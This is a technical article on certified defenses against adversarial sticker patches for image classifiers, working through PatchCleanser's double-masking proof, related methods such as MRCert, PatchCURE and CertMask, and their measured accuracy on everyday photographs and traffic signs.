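Voting defenses and PatchGuard are both weakened by basing each vote or feature on only a small part of the image. Larger pieces contain more information, but a patch then touches more of them. In a 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues call this conflict fundamental and seemingly impossible to resolve. They put the clean accuracy of such defenses on ImageNet at roughly 50 to 70%, compared with more than 80% for the best undefended models. Certified accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, so this loss also limits certified accuracy.

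For traffic signs, the problem depends on which types the classifier has to tell apart. A stop sign differs from a yield sign in shape, color and text, so useful evidence appears in many bands. A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign differ only in the first digit. Suppose two photographs are identical except for this digit, which is 7 columns wide in a 32-column image. With bands 4 pixels wide, only 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 bands include any part of the digit. The other 22 contain the same pixels in both photographs, so the network must give the same answers for them.

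Let q be the lead that these 22 bands give "30" over "80" (negative if "80" is ahead). At best, "30" leads by 10 + q on the first sign, and "80" leads by 10 − q on the second. Certifying a sign against a 5-pixel patch requires a lead of more than 16, so q must be above 6 for the first sign and below −6 for the second, and at most one of them can be certified. For both to be certified, the digit must be wider than 2p + b − 1 columns, which is 13 in this example. With a 7-column digit, even a patch 2 pixels wide is too large for both signs to be certified.

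No defense can avoid this problem entirely, because a sticker that covers the whole first digit can turn a 30 into an 80 and leave nothing of the original digit in the image. But a 2-pixel patch covers only a small part of the digit, so a classifier that uses the whole sign might still read it.

Levine and Feizi let their network abstain when a band lacks strong evidence for any class. This does not solve the problem, because q is then 0 and neither lead can exceed 10. Horizontal bands would work better, since digits are taller than they are wide. Part of a digit 12 rows high would appear in 15 bands, which could be enough against a 4-pixel patch but not against a 5-pixel one.

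Real photographs of two signs always differ outside the digit, so some images of both types may get certificates, but differences in light or background are not evidence of the speed limit. If the network can't distinguish the two limits using most bands, it may favor the one that was more common in its training images, and signs with that limit would then get most of the certificates. A good average over all 43 GTSRB classes could therefore hide very low certified accuracy for some speed limits.

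Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also suggest that digits are difficult for this method. Voting reached 96.5% clean accuracy but only 52.4% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches, compared with 60.4% for interval bound propagation. On a speed limit sign, the digit that matters takes up a much smaller share of the image than in MNIST, where each image contains only one digit.

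## Proof by masking: how PatchCleanser works

PatchCleanser covers a small part of the image with a mask and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest. If the mask hides the whole patch, the attacker can't influence the classification, and a good classifier can probably still recognize the sign because it sees most of the image. Voting defenses instead classify pieces of the image that are often too small to show which speed limit is on a sign.

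The defender doesn't know where the patch is. Suppose the defender has 36 masks, placed so that at least one of them hides the patch wherever it is. At least one of the 36 masked images is then free of the patch, but the defender can't tell which. A majority vote doesn't help, because most of the images still show at least part of the patch. Trusting a single prediction that disagrees with the rest doesn't help either, because that prediction could be the wrong one. An attacker who knows the masks could design a patch that causes an error only when one particular mask hides a corner of it.

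Xiang and colleagues solve this problem by adding a second mask, which they call double masking. The second mask should not change the prediction if the first mask removed the patch. If the first mask missed it, one of the second masks will remove it, and a wrong prediction should then change.

### Covering every possible patch

A mask is a grid a of the same size as the image, with 0 at the pixels it hides and 1 everywhere else, so the masked image is x ⊙ a. A mask set M is covering if, for every patch region r in R, some mask a in M satisfies

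a[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j)

The grid r is 0 under the patch, so a must be 0 there too. A single mask therefore has to hide the entire patch, and two masks that each hide half of it are not enough.

The simplest covering set has a patch-sized mask at every possible position, which means 37,249 masks for a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. Larger masks reduce the number. In a single row of pixels, a mask m pixels wide can hide a patch p pixels wide in m − p + 1 different positions. A row of n pixels has n − p + 1 patch positions, and k masks have to share them. If s is the distance between the starting points of neighboring masks, this gives

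s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

m = p + s − 1

The masks start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, and the last one starts at n − m so that it ends at the edge of the image.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of six pixels, numbered 0 to 5, and a patch two pixels wide, which has five possible positions. With k = 5, the formulas give s = 1 and m = 2, so each of the five masks is as wide as the patch. With k = 3, they give s = ⌈5/3⌉ = 2 and m = 3, and the masks hide pixels 0–2, 2–4 and 3–5. The first mask covers patches at 0–1 and 1–2, the second covers those at 2–3 and 3–4, and the third covers the one at 4–5.

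For a two-dimensional image, the defender applies the formulas to each direction separately. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the masks are m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction, giving 36 masks. There are 630 pairs of different masks, and pairing each mask with itself brings the total to 666, the same count as in Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

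The choice of k is a compromise between hiding little of the image and making few predictions. For the same image and patch, the formulas give:

| k | Stride | Mask width | Share of image hidden by one mask | Masks | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 | 33% | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 96 | 18% | 9 | 45 |
| 6 | 33 | 64 | 8% | 36 | 666 |
| 12 | 17 | 48 | 5% | 144 | 10,440 |
| 193 | 1 | 32 | 2% | 37,249 | 693,762,625 |

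Xiang and colleagues use k = 6 by default.

### From 36 predictions to one label

For example, a 32-pixel sticker in a 224-pixel photograph of a stop sign might make the classifier classify the sign as a 45 mph limit. The sticker occupies columns 70 to 101 and rows 110 to 141. Only one of the 36 masks, mask A, hides the whole sticker. It covers columns 66 to 129 and rows 99 to 162.

In the first round, PatchCleanser classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label and stops. This usually happens for images without a patch. It also happens if the sticker is so weak that the classifier recognizes the stop sign under every mask.

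If the predictions differ, the most common label is the majority, and each mask that led to a different label is a disagreer. PatchCleanser tests the disagreers one by one. It keeps the disagreer in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies each result. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns the disagreer's label, which is the second exit.

Suppose the sticker is so strong that it works whenever any part of it is visible. In the first round, the classifier then predicts "45 mph" under 35 masks and "stop" only under mask A, which covers the whole sticker. Adding a second mask to mask A only hides a bit more of an ordinary stop sign. If the classifier still predicts "stop" with every second mask, PatchCleanser returns "stop", even though only one first-round mask led to that prediction.

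A subtler sticker might fool the classifier only under five particular masks. The first round then gives "stop" 31 times and "45 mph" five times, so this time the disagreers have the wrong label. None of their five masks hides the whole sticker. When PatchCleanser adds mask A to any of them, the sticker disappears and the prediction changes to "stop". The two-mask predictions therefore disagree, and PatchCleanser discards that disagreer. After discarding all five, it takes the third exit and returns the majority label, "stop".

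The second round includes the disagreer's own mask. Hiding the same area twice changes nothing, so one of the 36 two-mask predictions is always the disagreer's original label. If all 36 agree, they agree on that label. Since one prediction is already known, each disagreer needs at most 35 new ones. The total never exceeds 666 predictions because there are only 666 different masked images.

Double masking can also cause errors when there is no attack. Suppose one mask hides the first digit of a 30 km/h sign and the classifier predicts 80. If it still predicts 80 under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns 80, even if the classifier predicted 30 under each of the other 35 masks alone.

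### Two-mask correctness and the proof

Let F be the ordinary classifier, x a clean image and y its correct label. F has two-mask correctness on this image if

F(x ⊙ a ⊙ b) = y for all masks a and b in M

The two masks may be the same, so F must also be correct with any one mask applied alone. The theorem is that if M is covering and F has two-mask correctness on x, then PatchCleanser returns y for every image x′ in A(x), that is, for every patch in the threat model.

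To prove it, take any such x′. Because M is covering, it contains a mask a* that hides the whole patch. By the threat model, x′ equals x everywhere outside the patch, so under a* the two images are identical:

x′ ⊙ a* = x ⊙ a*

They remain identical when a second mask b hides more of them. Two-mask correctness therefore gives

F(x′ ⊙ a* ⊙ b) = F(x ⊙ a* ⊙ b) = y for every b in M

Choosing b = a* shows that the prediction under a* alone is also y, which rules out a wrong label at each exit.

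- **Agreement.** All the first-round predictions are the same, and the one under a* is y. The label is therefore y.
- **Consistent disagreer.** PatchCleanser returns the label of some mask b after all the two-mask predictions that include b have agreed on it. One of those predictions uses b and a* together, and it is y. The label is therefore y.
- **Majority.** Suppose the majority label were wrong. The prediction under a* is y, so a* would be a disagreer, and PatchCleanser would have tested it before reaching this exit. All the two-mask predictions that include a* are y, so PatchCleanser would already have returned a label at the second exit. This is a contradiction, so the majority label must be y.

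Every run ends at one of these exits, which completes the proof. (In the published version, the last step names the third exit at one point where it means the second. The argument is unaffected.)

The proof does not depend on the patch's content or the network's internals. It holds whatever F predicts when part of the patch is visible, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing the defense completely. F only has to give the same answer whenever it receives the same image. PatchCleanser can therefore use any image classifier, while the voting defenses and PatchGuard need models that work from small pieces of the image.

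To certify an image, Xiang and colleagues check that the mask set is covering and then run F on the clean image under every pair of masks, without having to compute a patch. If F misclassifies any of these masked images, the image is not certified.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose F is wrong for just one pair of masks, a and b, and only a covers the patch. The second round for a then contains a disagreement, so PatchCleanser may discard a, the only mask that removed the patch. But the attacker still needs a patch that leads to a wrong label at one of the exits, and there may not be one.

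Two-mask correctness is hard to achieve on traffic signs because, as Saxena and colleagues point out, a mask can completely hide the small central symbol that distinguishes one sign from another, such as the digits of a speed limit. On their 32-pixel images, a 5-pixel patch requires masks 9 pixels wide, placed at 5-pixel intervals. Two of these masks, one above the other, hide an area 9 pixels wide and 14 high, enough to cover a digit 7 pixels wide and 12 high. Photographs of a 30 and an 80 sign that differ only in this digit look identical under these two masks, so at most one of them can be certified, as with voting.

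PatchCleanser can reduce this problem by using more masks. In the earlier example with bands 4 pixels wide, voting could not certify both signs against even a 2-pixel patch. With k = 16, PatchCleanser needs masks only 3 pixels wide for a 2-pixel patch, and two of them cannot hide the digit. However, it must check 256 masks and 32,896 pairs.

### What a certificate leaves open

Like other certificates, PatchCleanser's require clean, labelled test images. They give a certified accuracy for the test set but don't guarantee that the sign in front of a car will be classified correctly. How well that accuracy applies on the road depends on how closely real signs resemble the test images.

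As with voting, a car could instead check the camera image x̂ itself, by testing whether every two-mask prediction equals the classifier's own prediction F(x̂) rather than the correct label. If x̂ passes, the theorem applies with x̂ as the starting image, so no single patch has changed the label, though the label may still be wrong.

This check has a serious gap, which Zhou and colleagues identify in their work on MRCert. Suppose the clean image x passes, but an attacker adds a patch and the ordinary classifier mislabels the patched image x′. The mask that hides the patch restores the original prediction F(x), which differs from F(x′), so x′ fails the check. PatchCleanser still returns the right label for x′, but cannot certify it. The car therefore never gets a certificate when the sticker would have fooled an undefended classifier.

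MRCert closes the gap with up to four masks. For an image that may have a patch, it looks for one mask under which the prediction stays the same whichever three masks are added. If such a mask exists, the label has a certificate. Zhou and colleagues prove that every version of a clean image with one patch will get the right label and a certificate if

F(x ⊙ a ⊙ b ⊙ c ⊙ d) = F(x) for all masks a, b, c and d in M

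and F reads the clean image correctly. The reason is similar to before. The mask that hides the patch makes the attacked image identical to the clean one, and the condition ensures that three more masks don't change the prediction. This is much harder to satisfy than two-mask correctness. Four separate 64-pixel masks hide almost a third of a 224-pixel image, and there are 66,711 different ways to apply between one and four of the 36 masks.

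The guarantee also depends on the patch size the defender assumed. If the masks were made for a 32-pixel patch, there are some positions where no single mask covers a patch 33 pixels wide. For example, if the patch occupies columns 32 to 64, the first mask (columns 0 to 63) misses its last column, and the second (33 to 96) misses its first. In these positions a* doesn't exist, so the proof fails at its first step. For a 33-pixel square, this happens in only about 4% of positions, but an attacker who knows the masks can choose one of them.

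Overestimating the patch size is safe, since a mask that hides a large patch also hides a smaller one inside it, but larger masks hide more of the image. If the defender assumes a 64-pixel patch and keeps k = 6, the masks grow from 64 to 90 pixels and each hides 16% of the image instead of 8%. Patches of other shapes, or several patches at once, need different mask sets, but the theorem holds for any covering set.

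### Fewer predictions with the same certificate

If many first-round masks disagree with the majority, double masking can require all 666 predictions for one image. In an appendix, Xiang and colleagues give a faster version called challenger masking, which has the same first round. If the first-round predictions differ, the algorithm picks one mask at random as the candidate and another mask with a different label as the challenger, then applies both to the image. If the resulting prediction matches the challenger's label, the challenger replaces the candidate. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the challenger. It repeats this process until all the remaining masks have the same label.

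Two-mask correctness again suffices for a certificate. Any pair of masks that includes a* gives y, so a* wins every contest, whether as candidate or as challenger. It is therefore among the masks that remain, and their common label must be y.

Each contest eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. Certification still requires all 666 pairs, but researchers check those in advance on test images. Challenger masking is less accurate on clean images because it can accept a disagreeing label after a single contest, whereas double masking accepts one only if it stays the same under every possible second mask. Challenger masking is therefore more likely to accept a wrong label on an image that has no certificate.

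### PatchCURE: masking inside the network

PatchCleanser runs the whole classifier again for every mask, although most of the image is the same each time. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this repetition by applying the masks partway through the network. The first part of the network runs once, on the unmasked image, and produces a grid of features. Double masking then hides parts of this grid instead of the image, so only the second part of the network has to run again for each mask.

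This works only if the patch has not already affected the whole grid, so the first part must have small receptive fields, as in PatchGuard. The same formula gives the largest number of features the patch can corrupt. The second part can combine information from the entire image, which PatchGuard's features cannot do.

One of their designs uses a vision transformer that divides a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 tiles, each 16 pixels wide. In the first part of this network, tiles exchange information only within groups, such as strips one tile wide that run across the whole image. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three of the 14 strips, so it doesn't change the features of the other 11. Double masking then works as it does on a row of pixels, with n = 14 and p = 3. Masks three strips wide have 12 possible positions, which gives 78 distinct pairs.

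The designer can choose where to split the network. If the second part contains all 12 of the transformer's main layers, the result is PatchCleanser. If it contains none, it only averages the features and applies a simple linear classifier, so dozens of masks add very little computation. Splitting after the ninth layer is a compromise. In the example with 12 masks, the first round then runs a layer 45 times (9 + 12 × 3), compared with 432 times (36 × 12) for PatchCleanser with 36 masks.

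A certificate requires the second part to correctly label the clean image's features under every pair of feature masks. A patch in the image can change only the features in a window of known size, and some feature mask hides that window, so the PatchCleanser theorem applies to the feature grid as if it were an image. The certificate therefore has the same limits as PatchCleanser's, including the need for labelled test images and a large enough estimate of the patch size.

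However, the corrupted features represent a larger area than the patch, so each mask removes more of the image. In the example with strips, the patch covers 2% of the image, but each mask removes 3 of the 14 strips, or 21%. The early layers also can't combine information from distant parts of the sign. Moving the split to a later layer therefore saves more time but tends to make the classifier less accurate.

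### CertMask: one round of overlapping masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tries to eliminate the second round. It places the masks so densely that c of them hide each possible patch, where c is 6 in the main experiments. The classifier makes one prediction per mask, so the number of predictions grows linearly with the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows quadratically.

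A mask m pixels wide hides all of a patch p pixels wide if the patch's center lies within an interval m − p pixels long. To hide each patch c = u · v times, CertMask overlaps these intervals u times horizontally and v times vertically. For a square image n pixels wide, this requires

⌈u · n/(m − p)⌉ · ⌈v · n/(m − p)⌉

masks. Growing linearly does not mean that the number is small. For patches covering 2% of a 224-pixel image, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks with u = 3 and v = 2. If the patch is 32 pixels wide, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser's 36 larger masks require 36 predictions if they all agree and at most 666 otherwise.

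The title also promises "theoretically optimal" coverage, but this is wrong for images made of pixels. Lyu and colleagues claim to prove that covering every possible patch position in a row takes at least ⌈n/(m − p)⌉ masks. For the row of six pixels with a 2-pixel patch and 3-pixel masks, the formula gives six, but PatchCleanser needs only three. The proof assumes the patch's center can be anywhere along a continuous line, right up to the ends, while a real patch starts at a whole pixel and lies inside the image.

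If all of CertMask's predictions agree, it returns that label. If they differ and one label appears exactly c times, it returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. The idea is that the c masks that hide the patch should all give the correct label, while the patch causes the same error under the others.

For certification, Lyu and colleagues require that at least c masks completely hide each possible patch, a condition that depends only on the masks. PatchCleanser requires both a covering mask set and two-mask correctness, which depends on the classifier's predictions for the particular image. Lyu and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of images for which their procedure "verifies prediction invariance against any patch within the threat model", but neither version of the paper describes that procedure. The four theorems they prove in the extended version concern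 only coverage and the number of masks, and none shows that the rule returns the correct label.

Even a classifier that is correct under every single mask would not be enough. Suppose that 6 of the 1,176 masks hide the sticker on a stop sign, and that the sticker makes the classifier answer "45 mph" under exactly six others. "Stop" then appears 1,170 times, but the rule returns "45 mph" because it appears exactly six times. A stronger sticker could fool the classifier under all but one of the masks that don't hide it. "Stop" would then appear seven times and "45 mph" 1,169 times. No label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns the majority label, which is again "45 mph". Such stickers may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule them out.

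Changing the rule would not solve the problem. Suppose the predictions are "stop" under every mask that hides one spot on the sign and "45 mph" under every mask that hides another. The sign could be a stop sign with a patch on the first spot or a 45 mph sign with a patch on the second. No rule based only on single-mask predictions can distinguish the two cases, however many masks there are. PatchCleanser can, because it also makes a prediction with both spots hidden. A majority vote after a single round would be safe only if more than half of the masks hid any given patch, and in the example only 6 of 1,176 do.

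Correct predictions under each mask applied alone support certified detection, a weaker guarantee than certified recovery. At least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the predictions can never agree on a wrong label, and any disagreement can raise an alarm. Lyu and colleagues, however, compare their results with PatchCleanser's certified recovery. Challenger masking already has a proof of recovery with a number of predictions that grows linearly with the number of masks, and it needs at most 71 predictions for 36 masks.

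## Certified accuracy measured on general images and on traffic signs

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, so a single error in 666 predictions prevents certification. Good classifiers pass this test surprisingly often on everyday photographs, but almost never on traffic signs unless their training included partly hidden signs.

### Everyday photographs

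Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with three types of network, and a vision transformer did best. The table compares its results with those of the best certified defense on each collection before PatchCleanser's conference publication in 2022. The patch is a single square that can be anywhere in the image.

| Images | Patch size | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | Best earlier defense, clean | Best earlier defense, certified |
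|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNette (10 classes) | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 86.0% | 60.0% |

Without any defense, the same transformer classifies 84.8% of ImageNet images correctly, so PatchCleanser costs it less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

Part of the improvement comes from the transformer, which the earlier defenses in this comparison did not use. But PatchCleanser also certified 53.0% of ImageNet images with a ResNet, about twice the earlier record. The voting method from Salman's group certified only about 38%, even with a transformer. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the classifier nearly the whole image.

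Certified accuracy varied widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of some ImageNet classes, such as hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the images of screens and of Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed that looks much like several others in the dataset. Certified accuracy was generally higher for large objects, since a mask can completely cover a small one, but size did not explain all of the variation.

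Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 images from each collection to compare accuracy under a real attack with the certified figure. On ImageNet, an attack with 100 optimization steps at one random position reduced the undefended transformer's accuracy to 1.7%, while PatchCleanser kept 77.2%. With 200 steps and ten positions, the figures fell to 0% and 69.9%. PatchCleanser certified 63.6% of these images, so its accuracy under the worst possible patch is between 63.6% and 69.9%. It may be well below 69.9%, because the researchers computed the patches against the undefended transformer, not PatchCleanser.

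### The price in computing time

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image on one desktop graphics card, compared with 17 milliseconds for the undefended transformer. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 meters in 672 milliseconds.

Using four larger masks instead of 36 cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy against 2% patches from 62.2% to 44.3% (on a sample of 5,000 images). Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%. As the number of masks increased from 4 to 36, most of the gain in certified accuracy came early, and then it leveled off.

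These times are averages for images without a patch, where the first round of predictions is usually enough. At the same speed per prediction, PatchCleanser could take about 11 seconds on an image whose patch forced it to make all 666 predictions. Challenger masking, which makes at most 71, would take just over one second. Xiang and colleagues suggest spreading the predictions over several graphics cards and, for video, defending only some of the frames.

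Larger patches reduce certified accuracy even when the number of masks stays the same. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a 64×64-pixel patch (8% of the image) and 20.5% against a 112×112-pixel patch (a quarter of the image). Clean accuracy remained above 80% for both. Choosing large masks as a precaution therefore lowers certified accuracy much more than clean accuracy.

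### Training on partly hidden images

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but its results depend heavily on how accurately that classifier labels masked images. By default, Xiang and colleagues train the classifier with Cutout, an older technique that blanks out parts of the training images. They place two blank 128×128-pixel squares at random positions in each 224×224 image. The table gives certified accuracy with and without Cutout.

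| Images | Patch size | ResNet, no Cutout | ResNet, Cutout | Transformer, no Cutout | Transformer, Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2% | 41.6% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| House numbers | 2.4% | 0.9% | 65.3% | 18.4% | 71.7% |

The house numbers are Google Street View photographs, each centered on one digit. Of these images, they most resemble speed limit signs. Without Cutout, the defended ResNet classified 96.6% of the clean digits correctly but had certificates for only 0.9% of them.

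*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains the classifier on the pairs of masks that produce the highest loss, because an image is certified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair. Checking all 666 pairs for every training image would take too long. The paper's method, Greedy Cutout, tries each of the 36 masks alone, keeps the one with the highest loss, and then finds the worst second mask to add to it, which takes 71 predictions. A faster version first tries nine large masks and then only the small masks that cover the worst large one, so it needs only 26.

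The faster version raised the transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3% against 3% patches, but only from 65.2% to 65.6% against 1% patches. It also lowered clean accuracy by just over one point. The gains on house numbers were much larger, from 55.5% to 67.5% with ResNet and from 67.5% to 76.8% with the transformer, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether training on the defense's own masks helps. Drawing pairs at random from the 36 masks gave ResNet a certified accuracy of 50.4% on house numbers, lower than with ordinary Cutout. Choosing the most difficult pairs from the same 36 masks gave 69.5%, so the improvement came from the selection rather than simply from using the defense's masks.

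### Faster defenses and higher figures

Xiang and colleagues report that strong certified defenses need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. Their defense, PatchCURE, avoids most of the slowdown by applying the masks partway through the network. Its fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended transformer, and their clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet is 16 to 23 percentage points higher than that of earlier defenses with similar speed. These versions still certify fewer images than PatchCleanser, but slower versions match it.

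CertMask has the highest published figures. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for 2% patches on ImageNet, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser with the same type of transformer. They also report 99.0% on ImageNette, and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 for 2.4% patches.

However, Lyu and colleagues do not prove that CertMask returns the right label under attack, so CertMask's percentages are not comparable with PatchCleanser's. They behave like the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every mask, applied one at a time. Such a share should fall as different masks are added, because each one is another chance for an error. For 3% patches on ImageNet, the figure was highest (78.6%) when one mask hid each possible patch, and fell to 74.0% when six different masks did. Six identical copies of each mask, which add no new chances for an error, gave the same 78.6% as one copy.

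Certified accuracy of this kind guarantees only an alarm. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Minority Reports, an older defense that only raises alarms, reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% against 2% patches on ImageNet, close to CertMask's 75.5%. CertMask's advantage may therefore come from measuring a guarantee that is easier to achieve.

MRCert addresses a harder task, certifying the label of an image that may already have a patch on it. Zhou and colleagues report that it succeeds on 35.1% of ImageNet images with patches of 16×16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. PatchCURE fails completely on this measure because it has the same gap as PatchCleanser. Even for very small patches, a system that needs a certificate for each camera image would therefore not get one most of the time.

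### PatchCleanser on traffic signs

None of these results are for traffic signs. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 randomly chosen traffic sign images from the GTSRB test set, using 36 masks against a square patch covering 2.4% of the image.

One of the two classifiers tested was a small network with five convolutional layers, trained from scratch on 32×32-pixel images. The other was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on signs at 128×128 pixels. The patch measured 5×5 pixels for the small network and 20×20 for ResNet-50, and the masks measured 9×9 and 38×38, respectively.

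After normal training, the two networks classified clean signs with 97.9% and 99.2% accuracy without the defense. But PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the 2,000 signs with the small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50.

Saxena and colleagues traced the failure to the middle of the sign. They applied one mask at a time to the small network's images and measured the error rate for each position. Masks at the border led to errors on about 3% of images, but the four masks over the center, which hide the digits or the symbol, led to errors on 50 to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the sample had a certificate.

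Their remedy, mask-aware training, leaves the defense unchanged and trains the classifier on signs with two of the defense's own masks applied. They draw one mask at random from all 36. They draw the other from the inner 4×4 block of masks half the time and from all 36 otherwise, so it is an inner mask about 72% of the time, compared with 44% if every mask were equally likely. They also vary the brightness and never train on unmasked images. The proof applies to any classifier, so the certificates remain valid.

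| Classifier and training | Clean, no defense | Clean, with defense | Certified | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

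Certified accuracy rose by more than 50 points with both networks. The best result, 60.0%, is a little below the 65.3% that PatchCleanser achieved on house numbers with a ResNet and Cutout. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since GTSRB has 43 classes and the house-number dataset has 10.

The improvement looks larger than it is, though, because of the choice of baseline. Saxena and colleagues use the name "original PatchCleanser" for a version trained without Cutout, although they note elsewhere that PatchCleanser uses Cutout by default. The 1.7% and 4.8% they report for this version are similar to the 0.9% on house numbers without Cutout. Nobody has published results on GTSRB for PatchCleanser trained with ordinary Cutout.

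Saha and colleagues' results suggest that Cutout would have produced much of the same gain, since random pairs of the defense's own masks did no better than Cutout in their tests. Mask-aware training also favors the center, which may help on signs, but Saxena and colleagues did not test it without this bias. Training on the worst mask pairs for each image might raise certified accuracy on signs further, as it did on house numbers.

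The defense also hurts accuracy on clean images more for signs than for everyday photographs. An undefended ResNet-50 with normal training misread 0.8% of the clean signs, while the version with mask-aware training and PatchCleanser misread 6.3%, nearly eight times as many. A car passes far more signs without stickers than with them, so these added errors alone might lead an engineer to reject the defense.

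### Accuracy under an actual attack

Saxena and colleagues also computed a patch for each image, placed at a random position and optimized for 100 steps to cause any misclassification. With normal training, accuracy under this attack was slightly lower with PatchCleanser than with no defense. It was 72.8% versus 76.1% for the small network, and 74.6% versus 76.6% for ResNet-50.

According to Saxena and colleagues, classifiers with normal training misread the masked signs. The resulting errors outnumbered the attacks that the masks defeated. The difference for ResNet-50 is only about 40 images from a single training run, so it might disappear if the experiment were repeated. Still, the result is a reason to retrain an existing sign classifier when adding the defense.

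With mask-aware training, the defense raised accuracy under attack from 70.0% to 80.9% for the small network and from 80.7% to 85.7% for ResNet-50. Without the defense, the small network was less accurate under attack after mask-aware training (70.0%) than after normal training (76.1%), so training on masked images doesn't by itself protect a classifier from patches.

The best system's accuracy under the worst possible patch therefore lies between its certified accuracy of 60.0% and the 85.7% it achieved under this attack. There are two reasons to expect the true value to be well below 85.7%. The patches targeted the classifier without its defense, so an adaptive attack might do better. The attack was also weak. It tried only one random position per image and left the undefended networks with 70 to 81% accuracy. On ImageNet, using more steps and trying ten positions instead of one lowered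 PatchCleanser's accuracy by 7 points, even though that attack didn't target the defense either.

The patches were also all digital, and the images were cropped signs, so the test did not include printing, a camera or a detector that might miss the sign. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Sampling 2,000 of the 12,630 images is a smaller problem, because it adds only about two points of uncertainty to the 60.0%.

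### Can a network read a sign whose symbol is hidden?

In the 32-pixel images, two masks side by side can cover a strip nine rows high across 18 of the 19 columns in the middle of the sign. This probably hides most of the digits on a typical speed limit sign, but a certificate still requires the right answer under this pair of masks.

For many signs, mask-aware training teaches the network to use real evidence that it did not use before. A stop sign is the only octagon among the 43 types, and a yield sign is the only triangle that points down, so the classifier can recognize either from its outline. On a speed limit sign, the tops or bottoms of the digits may remain visible outside the masks, and a network trained on masked signs could learn to tell a 3 from an 8 by its edge.

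But the network might also use the background. Low speed limits are more common in towns and high ones on open roads, so houses or trees at the edge of the picture could help it predict the limit. It could also favor the most common limit when the digits aren't visible. Saxena and colleagues write that their training forces the network to rely on "peripheral cues" but do not examine which ones.

A certificate is valid whatever evidence the network uses, since the proof requires only correct answers on the masked test image. Certified accuracy therefore might not carry over to other roads. For example, a network that associates trees with a speed limit of 100 could have certificates for most 100 signs in the test set and still misread a 30 sign in a wooded suburb.

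The published totals don't show how much of the improvement was on speed limit signs. ResNet-50 with mask-aware training had certificates for 1,200 of the 2,000 images, and 1,349 of the images were not speed limit signs, so this total would be possible even if no speed limit sign had a certificate. That is unlikely, because Saxena and colleagues report that mask-aware training removed the concentration of errors under central masks, at least in the small network. But classifying a sign correctly under one mask is much easier than under all 666 combinations. Certified accuracy for each type of sign would show whether the defense works where types differ by one digit.

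A direct test would be to erase the symbol and have the network predict the speed limit. If it were still much more accurate than always predicting the most common limit, it would have to be using the background or something else that doesn't determine the limit. Pasting the digits of one sign onto another, with the surroundings unchanged, would also test this.

### Changing the signs instead

If signs are hard to defend because their types look too similar, another option is to redesign them. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) uses an algorithm to choose new symbols and colors that make attacks harder, but keeps each sign's outer shape because drivers rely on it.

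The algorithm first chooses a symbol for each type of sign. It compares the usual symbol with five alternatives from the internet, such as different drawings of a bicycle. It trains classifiers on signs with each version, attacks them, and keeps the symbol that led to the highest accuracy under attack. It then gives each symbol a single color and, while the classifier trains, adjusts that color in small steps toward lower loss on attacked images.

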